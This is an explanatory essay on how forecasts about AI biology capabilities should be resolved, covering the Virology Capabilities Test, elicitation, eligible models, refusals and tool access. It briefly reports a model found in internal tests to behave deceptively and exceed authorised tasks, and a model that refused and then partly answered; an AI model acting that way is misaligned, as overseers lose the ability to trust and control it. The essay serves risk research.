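# Which models, tools and test conditions count when a forecast about AI biology capabilities is resolved

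## Why a biology test score does not settle a forecast by itself

A forecasting question asks people to put a probability, a number or a date on something that has not happened yet. Researchers who study AI and biological risk use such questions to estimate when AI systems will reach a worrying level of skill in biology, and how much more likely an epidemic would then become. Each question needs resolution criteria, the written conditions someone will later use to settle it as yes, no, a date or a number. Even for a question as simple as "Will it rain in Lisbon on Saturday?", two honest people can disagree about the answer unless the question names a weather station, a minimum rainfall in millimetres and the hours that count as Saturday.

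The criteria also determine the resolution date, which is when the event counts as having happened. For an AI capability, this can be months or years after the capability first existed, because someone has to build a test, run it and publish the result. The criteria may also exclude some systems that could have passed, which can delay the date further.

Forecasters use tests, although the worry is about epidemics, because epidemics caused by attacks are too rare to show quickly whether AI has raised the risk. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, notes that biological attacks have been very rare and that data on terrorism are sparse. He estimates the chance of an epidemic from an attack by a lone individual or very small group at 0.15% a year. If AI systems enabled a further 10% of people with a science or engineering degree to synthesise a virus as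 complex as influenza, and also helped with planning an attack, he puts the chance at 1.0% a year, absent new safeguards. Both figures carry wide error ranges. Even if one of them were exactly right, the probability of a decade without such an epidemic would be 98.5% (0.9985^10) on the low estimate and about 90% (0.99^10) on the high one, so ten years without one would hardly help an observer tell which estimate was right. If an epidemic did come, investigators would still have to establish that people had caused it and that an AI system had helped them.

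Forecasters therefore look for something that changes sooner, often a test score. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. A stated score on a stated benchmark can then serve as the milestone that triggers a question. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, found that benchmarks made up about 40% of the companies' own biological risk evaluations at Anthropic, 50% at OpenAI and 80% at Google DeepMind. They see a good reason for this, since no other kind of evaluation lets outsiders easily compare results over time and between companies. A poor score is good evidence that a model adds little risk, but Ho and Berg call a high score "highly ambiguous" because benchmarks practically always leave out real-world complications.

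### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) measures how well a person or an AI system can troubleshoot laboratory work with viruses. Its makers describe it in *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, from SecureBio, an organisation that works on preventing pandemics. Each of the 322 questions sets out an experimental situation and asks what went wrong or what to do next. An image accompanies 221 of them, and the other 101 are text only.

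To write the VCT, SecureBio recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate-level research experience (the average was just under six years). 68 experts wrote more than 500 questions based on their own laboratory experience, and other experts reviewed and edited each question double-blind. SecureBio also removed questions that non-experts could answer with a web search, and 322 remained. The test leaves out general molecular and cell biology, along with a small portion of virology that SecureBio judged too hazardous. Test-takers can answer in multiple-choice or open-ended form, so "a score on the VCT" could refer to more than one quantity.

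For a human baseline, SecureBio gave virologists only questions from the areas they had declared their strongest. They averaged 22.1%, and Ho and Berg point out that they had internet access. OpenAI's o3, then the leading model, scored 43.8% on the whole test. Because those two percentages come from different sets of questions, it is fairer to compare o3 with each virologist on the questions that virologist was given, and on those o3 outscored 94% of the virologists.

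A human average of 22.1% seems surprisingly low for experts tested in their own field. The answer key records what a few virologists agreed on, and SecureBio concludes that individual experts are worse than expected at finding the consensus of their field, while leading models are surprisingly good at it. SecureBio also found a few consistent cases in which models disagreed with the key, and it has begun to ask how to measure progress where expert opinion is no longer a reliable standard. It does not claim that the test measures danger, and the techniques covered are standard ones that laboratories use every day for beneficial work. In the talk *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a SecureBio researcher says that each evaluation aims to measure one specific capability, and that a whole suite is needed to cover a single route to an attack.

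The first model to beat the median virologist on the VCT was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google released in February 2024, but SecureBio did not find this out until about a year later. A question with the trigger "an AI outscores the median virologist on the VCT" could therefore resolve to either the month of the model's release or the month someone published the score, because the wording does not specify which.

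### The forecasts of the Forecasting Research Institute

The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how to make and improve predictions, used the VCT as a forecasting trigger in a survey it ran from December 2024 to February 2025. Its paper *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises the answers of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, whom the Institute invited because they had done well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Of the experts, 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% held a doctorate.

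The Institute first asked experts how likely it was that people would cause, by any means, an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. The median estimate was 0.3%. It then asked how each of thirteen hypothetical AI capabilities would change that estimate. The median rose to 1.5%, five times the baseline, if AI matched the best team of virologists on the VCT, and to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4% when the experts assumed both that AI companies protect their models against attempts to get round safeguards and that the law requires sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders.

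The Institute describes the superforecasters' results as similar. A post on the forum LessWrong, *AI and biological risk forecasting key capability thresholds*, gives their medians for the VCT scenario as 0.38% before and 0.7% after. Their baseline is close to the experts', but their estimate slightly less than doubled, while the experts' rose fivefold. Anyone who takes the VCT milestone to mean a fivefold increase in risk is therefore relying on the experts alone.

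Most experts expected these capabilities between 2030 and 2040, and the median forecast for the VCT was after 2030. The Institute and SecureBio then ran the comparison and found by April 2025, within months of the survey, that o3 already matched a top-performing group of virologists.

The forecasts were off by at least five years, partly because respondents misjudged what AI could already do. When the survey opened, models that beat the median virologist had been on sale for most of a year, and hardly anybody knew. The level AI had to reach may also have been unknown. In its abstract, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* describes the baselining study, which measured that level, as a response to the forecasts. Respondents therefore seem to have been guessing when AI would reach a level that nobody had yet measured. They still underestimated AI, as the Institute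 itself says, and the choice of test conditions is unlikely to explain all of that error.

The trigger has been met, but the survey does not establish that the risk is now 1.5%. The same institute later asked a nearly identical question about 2028 to a new panel of 77 forecasters, again a mix of superforecasters and experts. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a median of 0.3%, which matches the old baseline even though the panel answered after o3's result. The two panels were made up of different people, so the comparison is loose, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that passing the VCT had by itself moved informed opinion to 1.5%.

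The new panel's main task was to predict the results of a laboratory trial by the nonprofit Active Site, which randomly assigned 153 novices to work for eight weeks with either the internet alone or the internet and AI models from the summer of 2025. The median forecaster expected 27% of the AI group to complete all three core tasks. Only 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% of the group without AI, a difference well within chance. After hearing this, the forecasters who returned for a second round lowered their median risk estimate from 0.3% to 0.2%. The trial did not test newer models, but it found that models of the generation that beat most virologists at written troubleshooting gave beginners no measurable help with laboratory work. Ho and Berg consider the VCT a good test, substantially more informative than its main rivals, but one can agree with them and still not treat it as a gauge of risk.

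### What the scenario fixed, and what a reader of it has to guess

The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its VCT scenario includes some of the conditions that a public forecasting question based on it would need. The summary specifies the test and the comparison, which is the best of five teams of virologists. It also limits the scenario to large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, and sets it in the first quarter of 2026.

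The summary also leaves open whether an unreleased model would count, whether the model may search the web or use other software, how many attempts it gets, and how much computing power it may use. It doesn't specify whether the test includes the image questions, what format the model answers in, or whose measurement would be final. The full study has supplementary materials with more detailed designs, and respondents may well have seen conditions that the summary omits, so these gaps don't prove that the survey was careless. But anyone who copies the trigger from the summary will leave the same conditions undefined.

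The conditions that are stated are also slightly inconsistent. The Institute writes of AI "matching" the top team where it reports the risk forecasts, but of AI that will "outperform" the top team where it charts the expected dates. A tie would meet only the first wording. The difference matters when scores are close. If we treat the 322 questions as independent draws, a score near 44% has a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points, so a model and a team of equal skill could easily finish a few points apart in either order.

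The timing condition also differs between versions. In one version of the summary, the caption to the risk chart describes a scenario in which testers perform the evaluation in the first quarter of 2026. In the memo version, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the caption describes AI achieving the results in that quarter. Read literally, neither wording covers a result from April 2025. Common sense suggests that the result should count, since a skill that o3 had in 2025 would presumably still exist a year later. But a person who resolves a question on which others have staked money or reputation may not be free to rely on that reasoning.

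### Model, scaffold and elicitation

Most of the missing conditions concern a distinction that the everyday phrase "what the AI scored" leaves out. A harmless example is a test of a hundred puzzles, each asking for the quickest railway journey between two towns with at most two changes.

The model is the trained network itself. When it gets each puzzle once and answers from memory, it solves 40. A tester then writes a program that lets the model look up the timetable, keep notes and check a route before it answers. With this program, called a scaffold (some people call it a harness), the same model solves 70. Next, the tester improves the instructions, has the model do every puzzle five times and scores only its most common answer, which raises the score to 80. Elicitation is everything the tester did to get the best performance out of the model, including the instructions, the scaffold and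 the repeats.

The numbers are invented, but the pattern is general. The network is the same in every round, and only the work around it changes. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's recorded score and the score it could have reached. If the tester had stopped after the first round and published 40, the gap would have been at least 40 points, and possibly more, since another tester might find a way to reach 90. If the forecast question were "Will an AI solve 75 of these puzzles by the end of the year?", the first two rounds would leave it unresolved or resolve it as no, and the third would resolve it as yes.

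Readers of published results often cannot tell which round of testing the results come from. Ho and Berg complain that the documents companies publish with new models often omit what kinds of elicitation the testers used and whether these were sufficient. These details would seem to reveal little to an attacker.

### Five choices

A criterion that rests on a test score has to fix at least the following.

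1. The eligible model. Developers open some models to any customer and others only to selected organisations or to their own staff, and they may also keep versions that they have not trained to refuse dangerous requests. The Active Site trial shows why the last kind matters: for some of its models, Parry and colleagues note, the experiment ran without the usual biosecurity safeguards, so its AI group was not working with quite what an ordinary customer had that summer.

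2. The tools and the scaffold. The VCT's human experts could use the internet. Fairness might suggest the same for the model. On the other hand, a forecaster who wants to know what the model itself has learned would switch the search off.

3. The attempts and the inference budget, that is, the limit on the tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes), time or money a system may spend at test time. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, put 27 models through ten independent runs on each benchmark. The average of ten runs and the best of ten are different numbers, and a question has to name the one it wants.

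4. The test version and the scoring. Justen used the VCT's text-only subset, so a result from that study and a result on all 322 questions are not interchangeable, even though people may refer to both as VCT scores.

5. The accepted source. The developer may publish a score, or a body that did not build the model may measure one. The two can differ in date as well as in value, and a question that accepts either needs a rule for when they conflict.

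The choice of human comparison is a separate decision that comes before specifying the model, tools, attempts, version and source. "Expert level" on the VCT could mean the median virologist, whom a model from February 2024 had already beaten, or the best of five teams, which o3 had matched by April 2025. If a criterion says only "experts", the resolution date could still differ by more than a year depending on the reading, even when the other five details are precise.

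## Deciding which models count: public, restricted, internal or without refusals

Suppose a developer has a model that beats every virologist on the VCT, but only the developer's staff can use it. Whether a forecast about that capability should resolve as yes depends on what the question writer wanted to learn.

A researcher tracking how fast AI is advancing wants to know whether the capability exists anywhere (an existence question). A seller of synthetic DNA deciding when to tighten its checks on customers cares more about whether people outside the AI companies can get it (an access question). An official estimating the risk from amateurs needs to know whether ordinary people achieve anything with it (a use question). Each question needs its own rule for which models count.

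For an existence question, every model should count, including internal ones and helpful-only versions, which the developer has not trained to refuse dangerous requests. For an access question, a model should count from the day a stated group of outsiders can use it, and only in the form that group receives. The question writer has to name the group, which could be any paying customer, organisations the developer has vetted, or anyone at all if the question counts only open-weight models, whose trained networks developers publish for download. For a use question, the criterion has to specify a group of people, a model they could really obtain, and the level they must reach when using it, because the model's own score isn't enough.

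The Forecasting Research Institute's VCT scenario mixes these purposes. Its trigger requires only that a qualifying model exist, but respondents used it to estimate the chance of an epidemic, which also depends on who has access to the model and how they use it. An internal model could therefore meet the trigger without creating the situation respondents had in mind.

### What people achieve with a model

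People who work with a model often score lower than the model does alone. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments on eight sets of written and computer-based tasks, including the VCT. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy answered the shorter questions over two months, alternating between tasks with and without AI. Another 47, who had science or engineering backgrounds and could program, typically did one long task, either with or without AI. Everyone could search the web, and the AI users could also consult several leading models of the time, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

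The AI users did better on seven of the eight benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues describe them as 4.16 times more accurate than the controls (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, roughly a 3.5-fold increase. A criterion that required novices to become "four times as accurate" would therefore be met if it were judged by the odds ratio, but not if it were judged by accuracy.

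On the VCT, novices averaged 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, which put them above the expert average but well below o3's 43.8% on the full test. Models working alone also beat novices with AI on a molecular biology test (49.2% to 25.3%) and on LAB-Bench, a benchmark of practical research skills (60.5% to 42.2%). But novices with AI beat the best model alone (27.8% to 21.1%) on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields. A few participants had found some of its questions online, which may have helped them.

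If the milestone had been 40% on the VCT, an existence question would have resolved as yes in April 2025, even though these novices scored well below that. If it had been 25%, both the model and the novices would have passed. The gap between their scores also varied so much from test to test that applying a fixed discount to a model's score can't reliably estimate a user's.

Part of the gap seems to come from how people handled the advice. About 83% of the AI users tried to verify what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when they compared answers from different models. Those who deferred more to the models tended to do better. Beginners may have had trouble telling good advice from bad. The project also paid most people who did the written tasks an hourly rate, with no reward for correct answers, so more motivated users might close some of the gap.

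The Active Site trial tested laboratory work rather than written answers. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that four of 77 people (5.2%) completed the core tasks with AI, and five of 76 (6.6%) completed them without it. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial can't rule out that AI cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. They calculate that, with so few people succeeding, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

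The trial's other results modestly favour AI. In the task of keeping cells alive and growing, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group, a difference just short of statistical significance. A later analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that people with AI succeeded on a typical task 1.4 times as often as people without it, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps of each task, even when they did not finish. AI most likely gave a small benefit that the trial was too small to confirm.

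The choice of outcome can reverse a resolution. Among participants who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the AI group's advantage in cell culture was statistically significant (79.7% to 62.5%). If a criterion requires only that "a randomised trial finds that AI significantly improves novices' laboratory work", one side can cite that comparison and the other can cite the preregistered primary outcome. The models also ran without their usual safeguards, so the trial could not have counted towards a use question that required the product as sold, even if AI had helped a great deal.

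A use milestone may also come much later than an existence milestone. After learning the trial's result, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected 7% of the AI group to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat of the trial and 11% in a 2030 repeat. But if a repeat found 25% success with AI and 5% without, their median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%.

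### Models that only some people can use

Until 2026, question writers could mostly treat "released" and "open to everyone" as the same thing. In *Claude Mythos*, Zvi Mowshowitz names only one earlier case of a developer at first withholding a new model from the public altogether, OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019. Three models from 2026 show how the usual wordings now differ in meaning.

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a small number of partners. Anthropic staff began using an early version on 24 February, according to the model's system card (the document in which a developer reports a new model's tests and risks), which Anthropic published on 7 April. Anthropic restricted access because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, and partners were to use it only for defensive cybersecurity. A biology question limited to public models would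 therefore have excluded it for a reason unrelated to biology.

Writing "released" instead of "publicly available" would not have settled the matter, because Anthropic's card uses "release" both to include and to exclude limited access. One passage explains the decision "to release the model to a small number of partners", but a footnote reads "the model has not been released".

Anthropic split its next-generation model into two products. According to their system card, Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block work in high-risk fields such as biology, while Claude Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and goes only to a few trusted partners. It is unclear whether the underlying model counts as publicly available, because anyone can use it, but not for the tasks a biology question is likely to be about.

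Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, which covers a later pair of this kind, shows where the two versions differ. On a benchmark of general scientific work, the public version scored 74.6% and the restricted one 75.3%. For a protein-design task, Anthropic gives 85.1% for the restricted version and no score for the public one. An access question should therefore name a configuration, meaning the model and the safeguards that apply to a given group of users. It should also state whether access has to last. Anthropic had to withdraw Mythos 5 for a time, and restored it to a set of American organisations after the US government lifted export controls. If the criterion requires a model to be "available to vetted organisations", the writer has to decide whether one day of access is enough or whether the model must still be available at the deadline.

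OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages. According to its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, a limited set of organisations got access on 3 September 2026, and paying ChatGPT users and software developers were to follow over the next few days. OpenAI held back the most advanced cybersecurity functions. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI rated the model's danger level in cybersecurity as "critical". For a forecast question about a VCT score, Astra could count as public within days, as long as the public version answers the test. A question about a function that OpenAI had held back would stay open, even though a model with the same name was on general sale.

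OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved the release on 28 September. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in its predecessor and a tendency to go beyond authorised tasks. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* adds that OpenAI will keep the underlying model and train it further for later versions of GPT-6, so the public may eventually get much of the same network under another name.

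| Model | "Exists" | "Announced" | "Publicly available" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Yes, by 24 February 2026, when staff began to use an early version | Yes, on 7 April 2026 | No, only selected partners had access |
| GPT-6 Astra | Yes, at some point before 3 September 2026 | Yes, by 3 September 2026 | Yes, in the days after 3 September, apart from the functions OpenAI held back |
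| GPT-6.1 Astra | Yes, by 28 September 2026, since OpenAI had tested it | Open to dispute, since OpenAI acknowledged the model only while cancelling its launch | No |

The table gives dates for models, but their capabilities can have different dates. The results in the Mythos Preview card come from the final version unless Anthropic noted otherwise, so the early version of 24 February may not have scored the same. The press reports on GPT-6.1 Astra describe failures of honesty and authorisation but give no biology score. Although everybody agrees that the model exists, it could not be used to resolve a question such as "Does a model exist that scores 60% on the VCT?"

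"Announced" is a poor condition for any of these purposes because a company can announce a model weeks after the model has passed a test or, as with GPT-6.1 Astra, announce that it has called off the launch.

### How refusals lower a score

Most leading models refuse some requests about dangerous biology. The refusal can come from the model itself, which is trained to refuse, or from a separate content filter that blocks the exchange before the model's answer gets through. If testers switch off the filter, the model can still refuse. A helpful-only version has neither safeguard.

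SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers two versions of this OpenAI model, both tested with the content filter off. One was the version OpenAI intended to launch, and the other, which SecureBio calls "railfree", was the same version without learned refusals. On a task about screening DNA orders, the launch version refused outright, while the railfree version set a new record. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore leads that benchmark only if the railfree version counts.

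If a tester counts each refusal as a wrong answer, the recorded score equals the share of questions the model answers multiplied by its accuracy on those questions. A refusal-corrected score leaves out the refused questions. SecureBio's (2026) report on GPT-5.5 gives an extreme case from the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, a test related to the VCT that covers pathogens of particular concern. GPT-5.5 scored 64.7%. Claude Opus 4 scored higher on the questions it answered, but it refused more than 90% of the test. If refusals were counted as errors, Opus 4 would have scored below 10% even if every answer it gave had been right.

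The corrected figure is imprecise when a model refuses most questions. A model that refuses nine in ten would answer about 32 questions on a 322-question test, so a score near 65% would have a standard error of about 8 percentage points, compared with under 3 for the full test. The answered questions are also not a random sample, because they are presumably the ones that look least dangerous, and those could be easier or harder than the rest.

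It can be unclear whether a model has refused. SecureBio found that the pre-release GPT-5.5 sometimes declined a task and then supplied part of the solution. On one task it opened every run with a refusal and still earned points. SecureBio's corrected score drops all such runs, while its uncorrected score gives credit for what the model submitted. A criterion should require testers to grade the content of the answer, as the uncorrected score does, even if the answer begins with a refusal.

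Developers avoid most of these difficulties by testing a helpful-only version. They want to know what the model could do if its safeguards failed, and they cannot learn this from a score full of refusals, because a low result could mean that the model either lacks the knowledge or refused to give it. The practice goes back at least to 2024, when OpenAI's *GPT-4o* system card described a research-only version trained to answer risky biological questions directly. Experts and novices worked with that version, with the ordinary GPT-4o or with the internet alone. Anthropic also used a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview for some of the tests behind its risk assessment.

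For an existence question, then, a criterion should accept the helpful-only score. If nobody has published one, it should accept a refusal-corrected score, provided the model answered nearly all of the test, say 90%. Counting refusals as errors would give the wrong ranking here, because a cautious developer's model could score lower than a less capable one that answers everything. Models differ widely in caution. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* used prompts that SecureBio thinks models should refuse. The least cautious model refused under 10% of them, and the most cautious refused almost all.

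For a use question, the criterion should require the product as sold and count refusals as failures, because a refusal gives the user no help. But determined users may get their answer anyway. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of the AI users gave no indication of difficulty with the models' safeguards. This evidence is limited, because participants who never mentioned safeguards may never have encountered one, and the figure doesn't measure how often safeguards failed. It is still a good reason to let people work with the model for hours and score what they produce, rather than infer their success from the model's refusals on a single attempt.

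When a forecast question is about access, the model version that counts should be the one available to the users in question. If the question is about what vetted laboratories can do, the version they receive should count, with whatever safeguards remain in it. If it is about ordinary customers, the public version should count. A helpful-only version that never leaves the company should not count in either case.

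The choice between the two scores may make little difference for the VCT, since the pre-release GPT-5.5 refused none of the test's questions and scored 52.0%. But SecureBio ran the model with the content filter off, so a paying customer might have had some questions blocked.

### A market that counts unreleased models

Mowshowitz wrote an unusually explicit eligibility rule for *Which High-risk threshold as defined by OpenAI will be reached first*, a market on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events. Traders choose among six dangerous capabilities that OpenAI listed in December 2023. One is helping a student who has taken an introductory course create a known chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat. A seventh option is that no threshold is known to have been reached by January 2030.

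The title states that a model counts "whether or not that LLM is released". The rules also cover systems still "in testing or training" and models from any developer. A model that would be high-risk without safeguards counts "even if all publicly available versions have mitigations in place", so Mowshowitz in effect accepts helpful-only results. He also fixed the definitions as they stood on 19 December 2023, so that later revisions by OpenAI could not change the criteria.

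This is a good template for an existence question, and a writer could copy the clauses on release, developer and safeguards almost unchanged. The trigger is looser, because a threshold wins when Mowshowitz believes "with 90%+ confidence" that a model has met it, and the rules don't specify what evidence he needs. In the comments, one trader asked whether advice on an old and fairly simple chemical weapon would count. Mowshowitz said presumably not, and promised to interpret the term as Anthropic had meant it, although the list was OpenAI's. Another trader asked what would happen if a model already on sale had met a threshold before the market opened. He replied that this threshold would win, which means a trader could lose to an event that had happened before the bet.

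In *Zvi's Manifold Markets House Rules*, Zvi says he follows the literal wording of a well-specified question unless that would plainly violate its spirit. This rule gives some protection against surprises. The clauses on unreleased models are specific enough for it to apply, but the phrase "known CBRN threat" is not.

By contrast, Manifold's *Will any LLM released by EOY 2025 be dangerously ASL-3* counts only released models and depends on whether one reaches a danger level defined by Anthropic. It resolved yes on 23 May 2025, the day after Anthropic published its system card for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had finished its tests by then, so a market that counted unreleased models could have resolved earlier if anyone outside the company had known the results.

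### Whether internal models should count

The main argument for counting internal models is that they give earlier warning. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview six weeks before the public learned the results. A rule limited to public models would never have counted Mythos Preview, and it would also exclude GPT-6.1 Astra, however skilled in biology that model turns out to be. If developers keep restricting their strongest models, a question limited to public models will increasingly measure release policies.

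Internal models can also be dangerous before any launch. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues in *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform* that other actors may steal a valuable model for reasons unrelated to weapons. In his view, the model could then spread widely, and the risk would grow as people learned to get more out of it. A question writer who cares about access can therefore add that a stolen model counts once outsiders can use it.

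But outsiders can't check a score on a model they can't run. Independent testing partly solves this problem. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, before its release, and published its own results. It says it issues such reports independently of the developers and intends to continue when transparency requires it. However, the developer still decides who gets access and what they see. During the GPT-5.6 Sol assessment, SecureBio saw several versions and reported on one "that was stated to be the representative launch candidate", so readers have to trust OpenAI's description of that version.

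Selective disclosure is harder to answer, because companies document the models they launch and have less reason to document those they abandon. If an outside tester publishes a passing score for an internal model, that is decent evidence for a yes. If nobody publishes anything, the capability may be absent, or a company may have chosen to keep quiet. Mowshowitz acknowledges this with the phrase "none known to be reached", but it means that his traders are forecasting disclosure as well as capability. Better wording cannot remove the problem, only make the condition plain, for instance by counting an internal model only if someone publishes its score, the version tested and the date of the test before the question closes.

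On balance, internal models should count in existence questions that have this kind of publication requirement, but not in access or use questions. A forecaster who wants both an early warning and a result that outsiders can check can ask two questions with the same test and passing score, one counting any model with a published result and the other counting only models that any customer can use. The gap between the two forecast dates then estimates how much warning the internal results would give. A third version could count only open-weight models. SecureBio estimates that these are about four months behind closed models in capability, and developers cannot withdraw them once people have downloaded them.

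## Specifying tools, web access and agent scaffolds

After settling which models count, a question writer has to decide what a model may use during the test. The options form rough levels: a model can work alone, run code, search the web, use specialised biology software, or act as an agent that plans its own work and retries failed steps.

The most useful studies test the same model twice and change only its tools, web access or scaffold. Few biology studies do this, and some of these publish their scores only in charts, so at several levels we know that tools help but not exactly how much.

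### A model on its own

Without tools, the model receives a question and writes an answer, which suits written troubleshooting well. *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* describes the VCT as a test of single-turn conversations, with one question and one answer.

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives an idea of how well a model can do without tools. Meta tested its new coding model and three other open-weight models on biology to learn whether releasing the new one would add to the risk from models already available. It provided tools for only two of the tests, neither of which was the VCT. On the 101 text-only VCT questions, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 40.7% (95% confidence interval ±8.3 points), against 22% for human experts. The model scored nearly twice as high without the internet access that the experts had, although the experts answered only questions from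 their own areas. A trigger set at the expert average would therefore resolve as yes with or without tools, but the result for a trigger of 45% might depend on whether the model had them.

A "no tools" criterion should require testers to switch off web search and code execution, because some commercial chat products use them without the user asking. It should also cover the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the question. Meta tried several system prompts for each model and reported the best result. Its own model did best on text-only biology questions with no system prompt. A criterion can safely let testers choose the prompt as long as it contains no biology.

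### Code execution

A model with code execution can write a program, run it and read the result. This helps with work that has to be exact, such as finding a short stretch of DNA in a sequence thousands of letters long, where a single misread letter makes the answer wrong.

*LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models with and without tools on the successor to LAB-Bench, which has more than 1,900 tasks. Tools substantially raised scores on the 400 tasks about biological sequences and the 14 about planning DNA cloning, and brought the models' scores closer together. The tools were mainly web search and code execution, which the testers switched on together, so the study can't separate their effects. Laurent and colleagues think code execution probably produced these gains, which seems right, since a search engine is little help in manipulating a long sequence.

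Meta's tests included the older LAB-Bench sequence task, with and without a Python environment containing four biology libraries. All four models scored below human experts in both conditions. Code can therefore help a great deal without bringing a model to expert level, at least for open-weight models of that generation.

A criterion that allows code should specify the programming language, the libraries and whether the environment has internet access. A program with internet access can download web pages, so "code but no web search" requires an environment without it.

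The criterion must also specify how the model receives its data. Laurent and colleagues could supply a DNA sequence in the prompt or as a file, but the interface for GPT-5.2 Pro did not accept the right file types, which artificially lowered its score on the file version. A resolver who saw only that score would mistake the upload problem for a weakness in biology. If an interface rejects a file, the tester should provide the contents another way or exclude the result.

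The same problem may affect LifeSciBench, OpenAI's benchmark of 750 life-science tasks written by 173 scientists. In *LifeSciBench*, Liu, Ho and colleagues gave each model the tasks' files through whatever interface they used for that model. GPT-Rosalind, the strongest of the five models they tested, passed 45.1% of the text-only tasks but only 28.1% of those with attached files or web links. GPT-5.5 fell from 29.9% to 21.9%. The paper attributes the drop to difficulty in using such material. The interfaces could also have contributed, or the tasks with files could be harder in other ways.

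### Web search

Search helps most when the answer is in a particular document. In LABBench2, models did much better with tools on questions about specific research papers (168 tasks), patents (121) and clinical trials (120). They gained less on questions about papers' supplementary files. The 86 tasks that required looking up records in scientific databases remained among the hardest even with tools.

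In Meta's tests, models did much better on LAB-Bench's literature questions when they could use a tool for searching papers. This was the only LAB-Bench comparison in which they reached the level of human experts. But Meta had loaded the tool with every paper the questions came from, so the models were searching a small library that was certain to contain the answer. A criterion that allows "literature search" would cover both that library and the open web, although the library is far easier to search.

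The best comparison of actual scores comes from medicine. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Tongyi Deep Research, a model built to search the web over many steps, on six sets of medical questions with search off and on.

| Test | Search off | Search on | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 89.00% | 91.28% | 2.28 |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 91.96% | 94.86% | 2.90 |
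| Medbullets | 73.15% | 76.17% | 3.02 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, 149 medical questions | 15.44% | 24.83% | 9.39 |
| MedXpertQA | 28.45% | 40.61% | 12.16 |
| MedMCQA | 72.47% | 87.34% | 14.87 |

The gain from search ranges from about 2 to 15 points, so no standard correction can convert a score without search into a score with it. The gains were also measured mostly on exam questions, and a virologist's practical know-how may be harder to find online. No comparable pair of scores, with and without search, seems to exist for the VCT. LifeSciBench does not provide one either, because Liu, Ho and colleagues allowed all five models unrestricted browsing and report no run without it. GPT-Rosalind passed 36.1% of the tasks overall, GPT-5.5 25.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 23.6%, but these figures don't show how much search contributed to each result.

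If question writers allow web search, the model may find the test's answers online, but forbidding search makes the test stricter for the model than for human experts who had internet access.

### Leaked answers

Wang and colleagues distinguish three kinds of leak. A search may return a page that only identifies the test, a page with the question or its source passage, or a page with both the question and the correct answer. They looked for the third kind by having another AI model read what the agent had retrieved.

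Leaked answers were common for older tests. On MedMCQA, the agent found the answer to 507 of 2,089 questions, or 24%. Google's Gemini Deep Research also found leaked answers. When Wang and colleagues gave it 100 MedQA questions, it visited pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of them. Newer tests leaked much less. Wang and colleagues put the overall inflation at no more than 4%, with the highest figure on the biology and chemistry questions of Humanity's Last Exam.

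On the harder tests, search probably helped mainly by letting the agent find relevant medical information, much as a doctor with a browser would, rather than by exposing leaked answers. On MedXpertQA, the agent found leaked answers to only 23 of 2,450 questions. Even if all 23 had turned a wrong answer into a right one, they would account for only 0.9 points of the 12-point gain. The leak detector misses some cases (it caught 83% in a check against human labels on Medbullets), but too few to change this conclusion. Forbidding search altogether to prevent leaks would therefore remove a mostly legitimate gain.

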